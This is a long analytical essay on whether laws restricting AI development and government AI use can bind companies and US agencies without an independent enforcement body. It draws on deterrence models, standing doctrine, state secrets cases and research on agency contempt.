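# Can laws restricting AI bind developers and government agencies without an enforcement body?

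## What it takes for a statute to bind

Laws that restrict artificial intelligence (AI) limit what companies may build or release and what government agencies may do with AI systems. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have written or proposed many such laws, including ceilings on computing power, conditions for releasing a model, and bans on particular government uses. Many of these texts leave enforcement to the same executive branch that they restrict, or to an attorney general with many other duties, and some assign it to no one. Even a valid law *binds* someone only if they act differently because of it, including when they would gain by breaking it. An *enforcement body* is an organisation with the legal power and the staff to detect breaches of a law and to punish or stop them.

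Suppose Congress forbids any company to train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations. (Training is the computation that turns data into a working model, and its size is usually measured in arithmetical operations.) If a company exceeds the limit, the firm that rents out the chips or the electricity supplier might notice, or an engineer might quit and talk. A prosecutor could then take the company to court, and a judge could fine it or order it to stop. Congress could also create a special enforcer. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate the field. People who violated the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

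The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would forbid the Department of Defense to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to track or profile people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. If an office in the department profiled protesters with a language model anyway, the protesters would not know. The people who might know work for the department, many of them under secrecy rules. The bill sets no penalty, names no enforcer and gives no one permission to sue. The Secretary of Defense may waive the ban on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time and must notify Congress within five days of doing so, but the bill does not require anyone to report a breach.

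### From breach to obedience

To enforce a statute, somebody has to detect a breach, attribute it to a person or organisation, rule that it was a breach, impose a sanction, and make sure the ruling is obeyed. One body may take all five steps or several may share them, but problems arise when no one is responsible for a step.

When a law sets a threshold on training, detecting that a developer has crossed it depends largely on what the developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed rules with such thresholds, including the EU's AI Act and a US executive order of October 2023 that President Trump has since revoked. None included an independent technical means of checking the figures. A developer could under-report a training run or omit it. It could also stay below the threshold by splitting the work or by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs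 of a bigger one.

Even after a breach is detected, someone has to decide who is responsible. AI companies often rent their chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as an open problem whether to blame the cloud provider (the firm that rents out the machines) or its customer. The paper tentatively suggests requiring the provider to report violations, because it will probably notice them sooner than an outside inspector. Inside an agency, more parties could be to blame: the vendor that supplied the model, the contractor that installed it, the officer who approved it and the analyst who typed the request. If nobody has the job of deciding which of them is responsible, each can plausibly blame another.

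Someone with authority then has to decide that the conduct broke the law, and statutory language rarely settles that question. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Slotkin's bill borrows the phrase. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A court can define it only if a case reaches the court, and until then the department's own lawyers decide what it means. Their interpretation has mattered more since January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

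To deter a violation, the penalty multiplied by the chance of it being imposed must exceed the gain from the violation. A company that expects to make $100 million from an early release, and sees a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, has no financial reason to wait. Fines deter agencies even less, because the money comes from taxpayers and goes back to the Treasury. Personal penalties for officials would be a stronger deterrent, but a federal prosecutor would have to bring the charge, and the president can pardon the accused even before a trial, as the Heritage Foundation's *Take Care Clause* notes.

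For a statute to bind, the losing party must also obey the court's judgment. Officers can seize a company's assets if it ignores one. A judge can hold agency officials in contempt, that is, punish them for disobedience, but the marshals who would carry out the order belong to the Justice Department. The EU has a milder version of this problem. Its AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), coercive measures on a member state's territory still require coordination with national authorities.

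### Companies and agencies

The state may be slow or short of staff, but the investigator, prosecutor and judge who enforce a law against a company all work outside it. A federal agency, by contrast, is part of the executive branch, and so is the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute it. Both answer to the same president. The Justice Department also usually represents the agency when someone else sues it.

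The law still binds agencies. The Constitution tells the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", which the Heritage Foundation reads to mean that the president may not break a federal statute or order subordinates to break one. Agencies therefore have a duty to comply, but there is no prosecutor outside the president's control to enforce it. Agencies also face some pressures that companies don't, such as needing Congress to approve their budgets.

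A president who likes what a company is doing can decline to enforce a statute against it, as happened with the ban on the video app TikTok. When that happens, a statute with heavy penalties works much like one without penalties.

### What a breach leaves behind

How hard it is to detect violations depends on whether the law restricts computing power, the release of a model or access to it, or how people use it.

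Computing power leaves the most physical evidence. Lawmakers like to regulate AI through it partly because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Large data centres show up in satellite images and building permits, which Epoch AI, a research group, uses to estimate the power and computing capacity of the biggest sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes Epoch's database, which at launch tracked 13 large US data centres with the combined equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a yardstick), roughly 15% of the world's stock.

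A ban on construction would therefore be fairly easy to police from outside. Senator Sanders's office presented a bill for one in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A cap on a single training run would be harder to police, because companies use the same halls for experiments, training and running finished models, and these uses look the same in a photograph of the roof. Epoch AI also estimates the computing power behind individual models, but it can sometimes give only a range because the companies disclose too little.

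The operator's logs are better evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which operators keep a register of the jobs on their chips and show that enough of the chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. An inspector can test an entry by re-running part of the job in a data centre that both sides trust, but this requires an inspector with a right to the records. Many of the checks on computing providers that *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses depend on the providers' cooperation, so it also raises the possibility of short-notice inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

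If a law requires a safety report before a model goes on sale, anyone can see when a company has released the model without publishing the report. It is harder to tell whether the tests behind a published report took place or were any good. Violations of restrictions on access are harder still to detect, since a company can use a model internally for months, or give a few chosen customers access, with little outward sign. Enforcement can also come too late, because once people have downloaded a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, no court can recover the copies.

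The only evidence of misuse may be the user's own records, such as prompts, outputs and perhaps a log of who asked for what. On a classified network, hardly anyone can demand to see them. Some drafters therefore include record-keeping requirements as well as limits on use. Liang reports that the 2027 defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. According to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Senate's version was still the committee's text in mid-October.

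Agencies are the hardest parties to punish, and the limits they face are mostly on how they use AI, where violations are hardest to detect.

### Who can act in the United States

The Justice Department brings federal criminal cases and most civil suits in the government's name. State attorneys general, who are elected in most states, enforce state law. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, a reporting law for developers of the largest models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Attorneys general can also sue a federal agency that has injured their state, but state law gives them little power over what the agency does. Federal regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write rules, investigate and sue, but they act against businesses rather than other agencies.

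The bodies that oversee agencies can investigate them but cannot punish them. An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress; the president can dismiss most inspectors general. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, can find that an agency broke the law, but the finding carries no penalty. Congressional committees can summon officials, demand documents and press for a smaller agency budget the next year. If an official defies a subpoena, the committee's chamber can vote to refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution.

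Some statutes contain a *private right of action*, a clause that lets private people sue over a breach. Without that clause, a suit against a company will usually fail, but people can often still sue an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets those harmed by an agency's action challenge it in court.

Anyone who sues in federal court to enforce a statute needs *standing*, which requires a concrete injury. In 1992 the Supreme Court turned away a conservation group that had sued under the Endangered Species Act, because the threat to a species did not by itself injure any particular person. A citizen who objects to autonomous weapons is in much the same position. Someone under secret surveillance may have a real injury but be unable to prove it. Being denied information can count as an injury, however, and in 1998 the Court let voters sue on that basis under a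 federal law that gave the public a right to certain information. A duty to disclose may therefore be easier to enforce in court than a bare prohibition, provided the statute entitles the public, and not only a government office, to the information.

An enforcer with all the powers it needs may still choose not to use them. This is *enforcement discretion*, and some of it is unavoidable because no prosecutor can pursue every breach. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs that states used for lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court would not overrule it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Take Care Clause and Executive Discretion in the Enforcement of Law* quotes the rule that a decision not to enforce is "presumed immune from judicial review".

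*Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty*, an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, argues that presidents may decline to enforce a prohibition in particular cases but need permission from Congress for anything broader, such as announcing that a law will apply to nobody. Courts have done little to enforce that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Prosecutorial Discretion in Immigration Enforcement* (2013) found no ruling striking down a non-enforcement policy for violating the president's duty of faithful execution, and warned that few people would have standing to seek one. It suggested that a challenge might be possible under the Administrative Procedure Act where a statute gives the agency specific guidelines for enforcement. Congress can write such guidelines into an AI law.

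### Five arrangements

A legislature that wants an enforcer for its AI law can choose an existing body or create a new one, but a new body does not always have enforcement powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted nine dedicated AI regulators, five of which, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have none. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

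A body is *independent* if those it polices cannot fire its head at will or give its head orders. Such a body has become much harder to set up in the United States. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress may not protect the FTC's commissioners from dismissal by the president. More than two dozen agencies had similar protection, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer give this protection to any commission that wields executive power, which includes making rules for private parties and suing in the government's name. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, kept their protection in a separate ruling that day.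 A commission without protection can still be independent of the companies it regulates, but it is not independent of the president and so could hardly police the president's agencies.

| Arrangement | Example | Against a company | Against a federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The surveillance ban in Slotkin's bill | A breach surfaces only through a leak or a private lawsuit | The same, and secrecy makes both less likely |
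| Self-policing | A developer's own safety checks; a department's internal weapons reviews | The company judges its own conduct | An inspector general can investigate but not punish |
| General enforcer | The Justice Department; a state attorney general | Has the power to sue, but many other duties | The Justice Department shares a president with the agency; a state needs standing |
| Dedicated body inside the executive | The agency that Sanders and Casar propose; the EU's AI Office | Can build the expertise to detect breaches; its political superiors can hold it back | Shares a president with the agency |
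| Independent body | The FTC's structure before June 2026 | Can act without fear of dismissal | Congress probably cannot create one with power to prosecute |

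## The view that a limit without an independent enforcer does not bind

People have doubted written limits on governments for centuries. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *Is the Imperial Presidency Inevitable*, James Madison dismissed purely formal limits as "parchment barriers" in 1788. On this view, an agency or a company will keep to a limit on AI while that is easy and drop it once it gets in the way, unless somebody outside its control can catch and punish it. Agencies would do this because they share a boss with the people who would have to punish them, and developers because they can weigh the burden of obeying against the penalty if caught.

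### An executive that polices itself

*The Executive Unbound* (2010), by the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, is the main academic statement of this view as it applies to government, and it goes further than most. Its thesis is that the chief restraints on a president do "not arise from law or from the separation-of-powers framework". Huq (2012) quotes and disputes this thesis in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*. Posner and Vermeule apply it to ordinary administration as well as to emergencies.

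Much of the book's argument is about information. An agency knows what it is doing and can act quickly, while Congress and the courts find out late, understand less of the technical detail and have weak incentives to learn it. By the time legislators respond to a new problem, they usually have to give the executive broad powers to deal with it. Judges, aware that they are unelected, hesitate to overrule officials who seem to understand the matter better. On this account, general statutes don't help much because they contain so many exceptions and loose standards that an agency can nearly always find a way to act as it wants. According to the review in Law & Liberty, the book treats the War Powers Act of 1973, which limits how long a president may keep troops in combat without Congress's approval, as having no practical force. The book attributes the longer survival of the Administrative Procedure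 Act to its flexibility, which lets the government do what it needs to do.

Posner and Vermeule's 2009 article *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* examines two cases. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress gave the president broad authority to use force against al-Qaeda. In the 2008 financial crisis, it gave the Treasury about $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. Legislators pushed back on details both times, but they were aware of their own ignorance, and the article concludes that all they could sensibly do was "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best". The Supreme Court did not rule on the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. It then ruled against the administration over the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay in 2006 and 2008, but did not order anyone's release in either case. Huq notes the book's finding that court orders account for less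 than 4% of all releases from Guantánamo.

AI fits this account well. The technology changes monthly, and the department that uses a model knows far more about that use than any congressional committee. Under the surveillance ban in Slotkin's bill, the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide what counts as an individual legal basis for profiling someone. The Pentagon would also hold the prompts and logs, and the president's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. Officials could also classify the logs and the lawyers' opinion, and a permissive reading of the statute is hard to challenge if nobody outside the executive knows it exists.

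A president can also disable a watchdog without abolishing it. In February 2025 President Trump removed a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to their dismissal. Another member's term ended that month, leaving the board with too few members to decide cases until October, according to Executive Functions' *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In*. An official fired for refusing to run an unlawful AI search would have had to wait until then for a decision. Liberal Currents' *Reconstructing the Executive Branch*, an essay from Trump's second term, lists impounded funds, unlawful firings and a war that Congress never declared, and concludes that neither norms nor law can fully check such a president. This claim is more cautious than the book's because it leaves open that norms and law can partly check him.

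The book describes politics as a restraint on presidents, but Posner recalls in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed* that many readers took it as praise of unlimited power, at a time when he had just co-written an article arguing that a court might block Trump's border wall. Presidents want re-election or a good name in history, and both require public trust. One way to earn that trust is to accept a constraint that a badly motivated president would find too restrictive, such as disclosing information or setting up an independent commission. On this theory, an AI watchdog could work for as long as the president values the trust gained by keeping it over the freedom gained by abolishing it.

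But the public can only react to what it learns. If an agency uses AI on a classified network, voters don't know about it and the president loses no trust. The book's own theory therefore predicts the least restraint for secret uses of AI, where a breach is also hardest to detect. Healy, who reviewed the book, vehemently rejects the idea that Americans should welcome an unconstrained presidency, but he thinks the book makes a powerful case that they have one.

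### How a suit against an agency fails

If prosecutors will not act, the obvious alternative is a private lawsuit. Suppose Slotkin's bill becomes law and a protest organiser suspects that the Pentagon has profiled her with a language model. She has to prove standing, meaning a concrete injury of her own, before a judge considers whether the department broke the law.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) shows how hard that is when the programme is secret. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad. Their work required them to talk to people whom the government was likely to be watching, so they expected it to pick up their own calls and emails. By five votes to four, the Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs depended on a chain of five guesses:

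1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use the 2008 law to do so, and not one of its other powers.
3. The special court that supervises such surveillance would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs would be on the line when it happened.

Some of the plaintiffs had already spent money to avoid surveillance, for instance by travelling to meet people in person. The Court refused to count those costs, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money on precautions. At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. The Court rejected this on the grounds that plaintiffs have to prove their own standing and that a terrorist could use such a procedure to find out whether he was under surveillance. It also rejected the argument that if these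 plaintiffs could not sue, nobody could.

The organiser would face the second guess in a new form. Even if she could show that the Pentagon had a file on her, she would have to show that AI had helped to compile it, because the bill does not forbid an analyst to do the same work by hand. She would have one small advantage over the *Clapper* plaintiffs, because she would claim only that the department had broken a statute. They claimed that a statute was unconstitutional, and the Court is especially strict about standing in such cases. But a special court reviewed the surveillance in *Clapper* before it began, and Slotkin's bill provides for no such review.

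A clause in an AI statute that let "any member of Congress" or "any citizen" sue would achieve little by itself, because Congress cannot remove the standing requirement by granting a right to sue to someone who would otherwise lack standing. The U.S. Supreme Court stated this limit in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). Six members of Congress had sued over the Line Item Veto Act, which let the president cancel individual spending items after signing them into law. The act allowed any member of Congress to sue, but the Court held that the six lacked standing because they had lost political power shared by every member, not something that belonged to them personally.

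*Raines* left open the possibility of a suit authorised by a full chamber. The six members who sued had no such authorisation, and the Congressional Research Service (2012) found that members or committees authorised to sue for a whole House had since been able to establish standing. But a chamber has to vote to authorise the suit, and a majority from the president's party has little reason to do so.

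Even if the organiser gets past standing because somebody leaks her file, the government can invoke the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. Inside Privacy recounts how Muslims in California who accused the FBI of spying on their community lost most of their claims because a trial judge found that hearing them would risk disclosing classified information. An appeals court ruled that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law on national security wiretaps, had displaced the privilege. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that it had not in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022).

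Even a plaintiff with evidence can lose because the statute offers no remedy. The plaintiffs in *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. Obama* (2012) met every one of these obstacles. In 2004 the government accidentally gave an Islamic charity a top-secret document that may have shown warrantless wiretapping of the charity or its lawyers. The charity and its lawyers sued in 2006. The courts excluded the document as a state secret, and without it the charity could not prove an injury. The plaintiffs then rebuilt their case from public evidence, including the FBI's admission that it had used surveillance in its investigation of the charity, and won. The trial judge awarded two of the lawyers $20,400 each, plus about $2.5 million in legal fees. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then ended the case because the statute offered the plaintiffs no remedy.

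The Ninth Circuit reversed the entire award. The surveillance act lets victims sue any "person" who breaks it, but its definition of a person covers officials and companies and does not mention the United States. The government is immune from claims for money unless Congress clearly waives that immunity, and Congress had not done so for this provision. Legislators drafted a waiver in 2001 but deleted it the next day. The court also upheld the dismissal of the claim against the FBI's director personally.

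Better drafting could remove some of these obstacles. Congress can explicitly waive the government's immunity, and it can try to override the state secrets privilege in the same way. A plaintiff who seeks only an order to stop, and not money, can often avoid the immunity problem by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act. But the Constitution requires standing, so Congress cannot remove that requirement, and standing is the hardest thing to prove when a programme is secret. This is the best argument for a public enforcer with a right to see an agency's records, who would not have to guess what the agency had done.

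### What a fine is worth to a developer

A developer has no power over the prosecutor and cannot classify its records, so the case against unenforced limits on companies rests on money. In the standard model of deterrence, a company that cares only about profit obeys a law when

cost of compliance < *p* × *F*

where *F* is the penalty and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. The cost of compliance includes any profit that the company gives up by obeying.

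Under SB 53, California's reporting law, *F* is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.002% for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

The chance of paying the fine, *p*, is smaller than it looks, because detection, attribution, a ruling and a sanction must all succeed in turn. If each step has a 70% chance of success given that the previous one succeeded, *p* is only 24%. If the maximum fine is $1 million and a report required by law would cost $200,000 in staff time, the company will write the report if *p* is above 20%, so even modest enforcement might be enough. But if proper safety tests would delay a new model by a month and the delay would cost $100 million in profit, the company would lose less money by skipping the tests, even if *p* were 100%.

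The table gives the expected loss from skipping the tests under different assumptions. In the last column, a court also takes the model off the market for three months, at a loss of $100 million a month.

| Chance of a penalty | One violation | 100 violations | One violation and a three-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $10 million | $30 million |
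| 50% | $500,000 | $50 million | $151 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $100 million | $301 million |

If one episode counted as a hundred violations, the company would break even by obeying only if punishment were certain. The number depends on how the statute defines a violation and how a judge counts them. The halt works much better because it makes obeying cheaper once *p* passes about 33%, and the fine contributes almost nothing to that result. A legislature that wants to influence large developers would therefore do better to let courts stop a release than to double the fine.

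A fine that scales with a company's revenue also helps. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare the EU's AI Act with AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency rules. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, enough to outweigh the $100 million delay at any *p* above 7%. AB 2013 doesn't specify an enforcer. The state would probably have to use its general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, less than two seconds of the same company's revenue.

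Shen and colleagues also point out that a developer who publishes an honest account of its training data may give evidence to copyright holders and privacy regulators. It may then be rational for the developer to break the disclosure law and risk a small penalty to avoid a much larger one.

Their evidence on *p* comes from food labels, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 1994 the agency tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. So *p* can be close to zero even when a law has an enforcer with legal powers, if that enforcer has few people to check hundreds of thousands of claims.

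The same agency does much better with medical devices. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and rated the FDA's regime for AI-based devices the strongest on accountability, although the ratings are one analyst's judgment. Makers need the agency's authorisation before they can sell a device, and the agency can later recall the product or withdraw the authorisation. Selling without permission is easy to notice, and a company that does it can lose the whole product, so both *p* and *F* are high. Rules for AI developers that depend on published documents are more like the rules for food labels.

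Competition makes obedience more expensive. Suppose compliance costs each of two rival developers $10 million in direct work, and a developer that obeys while its rival does not also loses $90 million in business to the rival. Each will then obey only if the expected penalty for breaking the law is above $100 million, whatever it thinks the other will do. If the expected penalty is $50 million, both break the law and lose $50 million each, instead of the $10 million each would have lost if both had obeyed. Both would be better off with a stricter enforcer, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation it would not follow alone. A stricter enforcer doesn't help if the law can't be enforced against the rival.

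Competitors can also enforce a law. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over how Coca-Cola marketed a pomegranate juice product, using a federal statute that lets competitors sue over deceptive claims. An AI developer has the expertise to spot a competitor's false safety report and a motive to act on it, but it needs a statute that lets it sue.

The model leaves out other reasons to comply. A company can lose customers, government contracts or investors when a breach becomes public, even if no prosecutor acts. If the company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 1% of it in a scandal and sees a 20% chance of one, the expected loss is $100 million, five hundred times the expected loss from a $1 million fine at the same odds. Engineers can also refuse to take part in a breach or tell a journalist about it, and executives may obey the law because it is the law. These pressures are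 weakest when the breach is technical and dull, such as a test that the company ran badly and reported as a success.

### What would count against the view

Compliance is little evidence for or against this view when an agency keeps to a limit it never wanted to break, or when a developer publishes a report it would have written anyway. An absence of known breaches is also weak evidence, because outsiders cannot distinguish a classified breach from full compliance. Evidence against the view would be a case where an agency or company gave up something it wanted in order to obey a limit, even though nobody outside could punish a breach and the public would not have noticed one.

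Huq offers two cases against the book, though both took place in public. In September 2008, as officials warned that the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson knelt before the Speaker of the House to plead for legislation. President Obama did not carry out his plan to empty Guantánamo after Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money on moving the prisoners. Posner and Vermeule argue that the administration deferred to Congress in 2008 because it had lost popularity and was too weak to defy Congress as it had after 2001. Since the administration was short of both popularity and legal authority, the episode cannot show which of the two held it back. A better test would be a case in which an agency under a popular president dropped a useful secret programme because its lawyers read a statute as forbidding it.

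AI developers often owe similar reports in California and the European Union. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is about 1,500 times larger in the EU. If fines drive compliance, as the deterrence model holds, the company should prepare its EU report more carefully. Equal care in both reports would count against the model, unless the company had written one document for both.

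## The view that lawyers, courts, budgets and careers make limits bind

Jack Goldsmith studied the same years as Posner and Vermeule and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2003 and 2004 he ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the rest of the executive branch what the law allows, and he withdrew some of its opinions on interrogating prisoners. He argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that the presidency faced more scrutiny after September 11 than in any earlier war. Reporters exposed secret prisons, the CIA's own inspector general criticised its interrogations, and human rights lawyers sued over Guantánamo and made agencies release documents. These people could not punish the president, but in Goldsmith's account they forced so many changes on the Bush administration's programmes that President Obama could keep most of what was left.

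On this view, officials obey because they need things from other people, such as a lawyer's approval, next year's budget or a job after government. If those people avoid lawbreakers, an official may keep to a limit on AI even without expecting prosecution. Companies depend in a similar way on investors, insurers, customers and staff. Goldsmith's evidence also shows that outside pressure can be slow. The CIA began the harsh interrogations in 2002, and most of the pressure came after press reports in 2004 and 2005.

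### Lawyers who have to approve

Officials usually ask a lawyer before trying something legally doubtful. In a large department they ask the general counsel's office, and the hardest questions go to OLC, whose answers the executive branch treats as binding. Suppose Slotkin's bill has become law and a Pentagon office wants to run a language model over protesters' social media posts. The commander, the contracting officer and the people who hold the data will each want a lawyer to clear it first, because any of them might later have to explain it to an investigator. If the lawyer says no, they may refuse to go ahead.

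Officials may also fear prosecution under the next administration. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a new president's Justice Department can still charge crimes from any point in a predecessor's single term. After a two-term presidency, it is generally too late to charge crimes from the first three years. A written legal opinion is the best protection. In 2009 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute CIA interrogators who had kept within the advice of its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Officials therefore have a strong reason to seek a lawyer's approval, but a single permissive opinion can remove the fear of prosecution for everyone who relies on it.

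Slotkin's bill does not create a crime, and prosecutions of senior officials are rare in any case. Parrillo's *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018) mentions at least three high-ranking agency officials whom the Justice Department had successfully prosecuted for misconduct in the previous decade. One had lied about stocks, one had given information to a lover, and one was caught up in a lobbying scandal, but none had carried out an agency policy that a statute forbade.

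Bradley and Morrison (2013), in *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*, consider how law could constrain a president when no court is likely to rule. Government lawyers may have absorbed legal norms and apply them without being threatened. Opponents can also do more political damage to a president over an action that looks illegal than over one that looks merely unwise. The essay compares this problem with the older questions of whether precedent constrains the Supreme Court and whether international law constrains states. Bradley and Morrison do not claim to have measured the effect, but they suggest how researchers might study it.

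Morrison has also argued that OLC's relative independence is useful to presidents, because an opinion from a lawyer who always says yes would persuade nobody. According to NYU Law's *Presidential Practice*, he added that legal justification constrains a president only while the press, Congress, the legal profession and civil society pay attention to it. If the Pentagon classified both its use of a model and the legal opinion behind it, the only remaining constraint would be the lawyers' consciences.

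A president can also look for a more agreeable lawyer. In 2011 the acting head of OLC and the Pentagon's general counsel both concluded that the War Powers Act required President Obama to end or scale back the air campaign in Libya, because Congress had not approved it within 60 days. Obama accepted the looser reading of the White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser and continued the campaign. He still wanted a legal justification, as Bradley and Morrison would predict, but the 60-day limit didn't bind him.

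### Inspectors, committees, leakers and plaintiffs

An inspector general can read an agency's files, including most classified ones, and question its staff. The effect of the inspector general's report depends on what its readers do.

Inspectors general also receive complaints from staff. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence officer can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 an officer used this procedure to report President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld the complaint from the committees on the Justice Department's advice, but the inspector general told them it existed. The House impeached Trump three months later. The Senate acquitted him,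 and in April 2020 he fired the inspector general.

Congressional committees that control budgets can influence an agency even where they have no legal power over it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress may not give part of itself a veto over executive decisions. Agencies still asked the appropriations committees for permission to move money between programmes for decades, because the same members would write next year's budget. A committee could use this influence to enforce a limit on AI, provided its majority wanted to confront the president.

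The Freedom of Information Act avoids the standing problem, because anyone can request an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. But properly classified records are exempt, and an agency might destroy records it should hand over. Parrillo recounts how the American Civil Liberties Union sued several agencies in 2004 for records about the interrogation of prisoners abroad. The judge ordered the agencies to produce them, and in 2007 it emerged that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations after the order. At a hearing, the judge asked what a contempt finding would achieve "except to write a newspaper headline". He eventually awarded the group legal fees but did not hold the CIA in contempt.

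People can sue an agency most easily over something it did to them that they were certain to notice. In June 2026 immigration agents in Pennsylvania arrested Nain Vasquez Gonzalez, about two months after a court had ordered his release from detention. Officials said the agents had used a photograph and facial-recognition software on their phones and believed he resembled a man they were looking for. The agents detained him for about 11 hours. In October a magistrate judge held the attorney general, the homeland security secretary and a local immigration director in civil contempt and ordered them to pay his legal fees, according to Afram News' *Federal Judge Holds Trump Officials in Civil Contempt Over Unlawful Immigration Arrest*.

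Vasquez Gonzalez could easily show an injury, but the agency still held the evidence. Officials were slow to identify the arresting officer and did not produce the body-camera footage the judge had ordered. One officer said his camera's battery had not been charged. Parrillo (2019) found that the judge's lack of information about the agency is the central problem in disputes like this. A limit on AI is therefore likely to bind better if breaking it leads to an arrest or a refused benefit than if it only adds an entry to a secret file, but plaintiffs will still need the law to require good records.

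### When an agency disobeys a judge

Parrillo's 2018 study is the most thorough evidence on whether agencies obey courts that cannot easily punish them. He and his assistants searched a database of judicial opinions and found more than 650, nearly all from after 1945, in which a court seriously considered holding a federal agency or official in contempt. In 67 of them, a court had found the agency or official in contempt. They also searched district court dockets since about 1990 and found more than 1,400 suits with contempt proceedings against an agency, roughly one a week, and 15 more contempt findings. Parrillo also interviewed about a dozen lawyers with long experience of suing or defending agencies.

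Higher courts stopped nearly every serious punishment. Judges tried to fine an agency in 13 cases, but only three fines survived, all of them tiny and not appealed by the agency. One fine that failed was $500,000 a day against the Army Corps of Engineers, about 4% of its daily budget.

| What the judge imposed or tried to impose | Cases | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the agency | 13 | 3 |
| Imprisonment of an official, or a credible threat of it | 4 | 3 |
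| Fine on an official | 9 | 4 |
| Fine on a government lawyer for misconduct in the case | 7 | 5 |
| An adverse outcome for the agency within the lawsuit | 4 | 4 |
| Professional discipline for a government lawyer | 2 | 2 |
| A contempt finding alone, or with limited legal fees | 43 | 36 |

Yet agencies often gave way at the mere threat of a contempt finding. An official told the political scientist Robert Hume, whose interviews Parrillo cites, "If we think there might be a contempt citation, we will back off". Parrillo attributes this to shame. Senior officials move among lawyers, lobbyists, journalists and congressional staff who expect the government to obey courts, and a contempt finding damages an official's reputation with all of them. Interior Department staff set aside a plan to check accounts by statistical sampling, and left it aside for over a year, because a judge had called the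 idea "contemptuous". The Justice Department's career litigators, who defend most agencies, have another reason to urge compliance, since they will appear before the same judges again.

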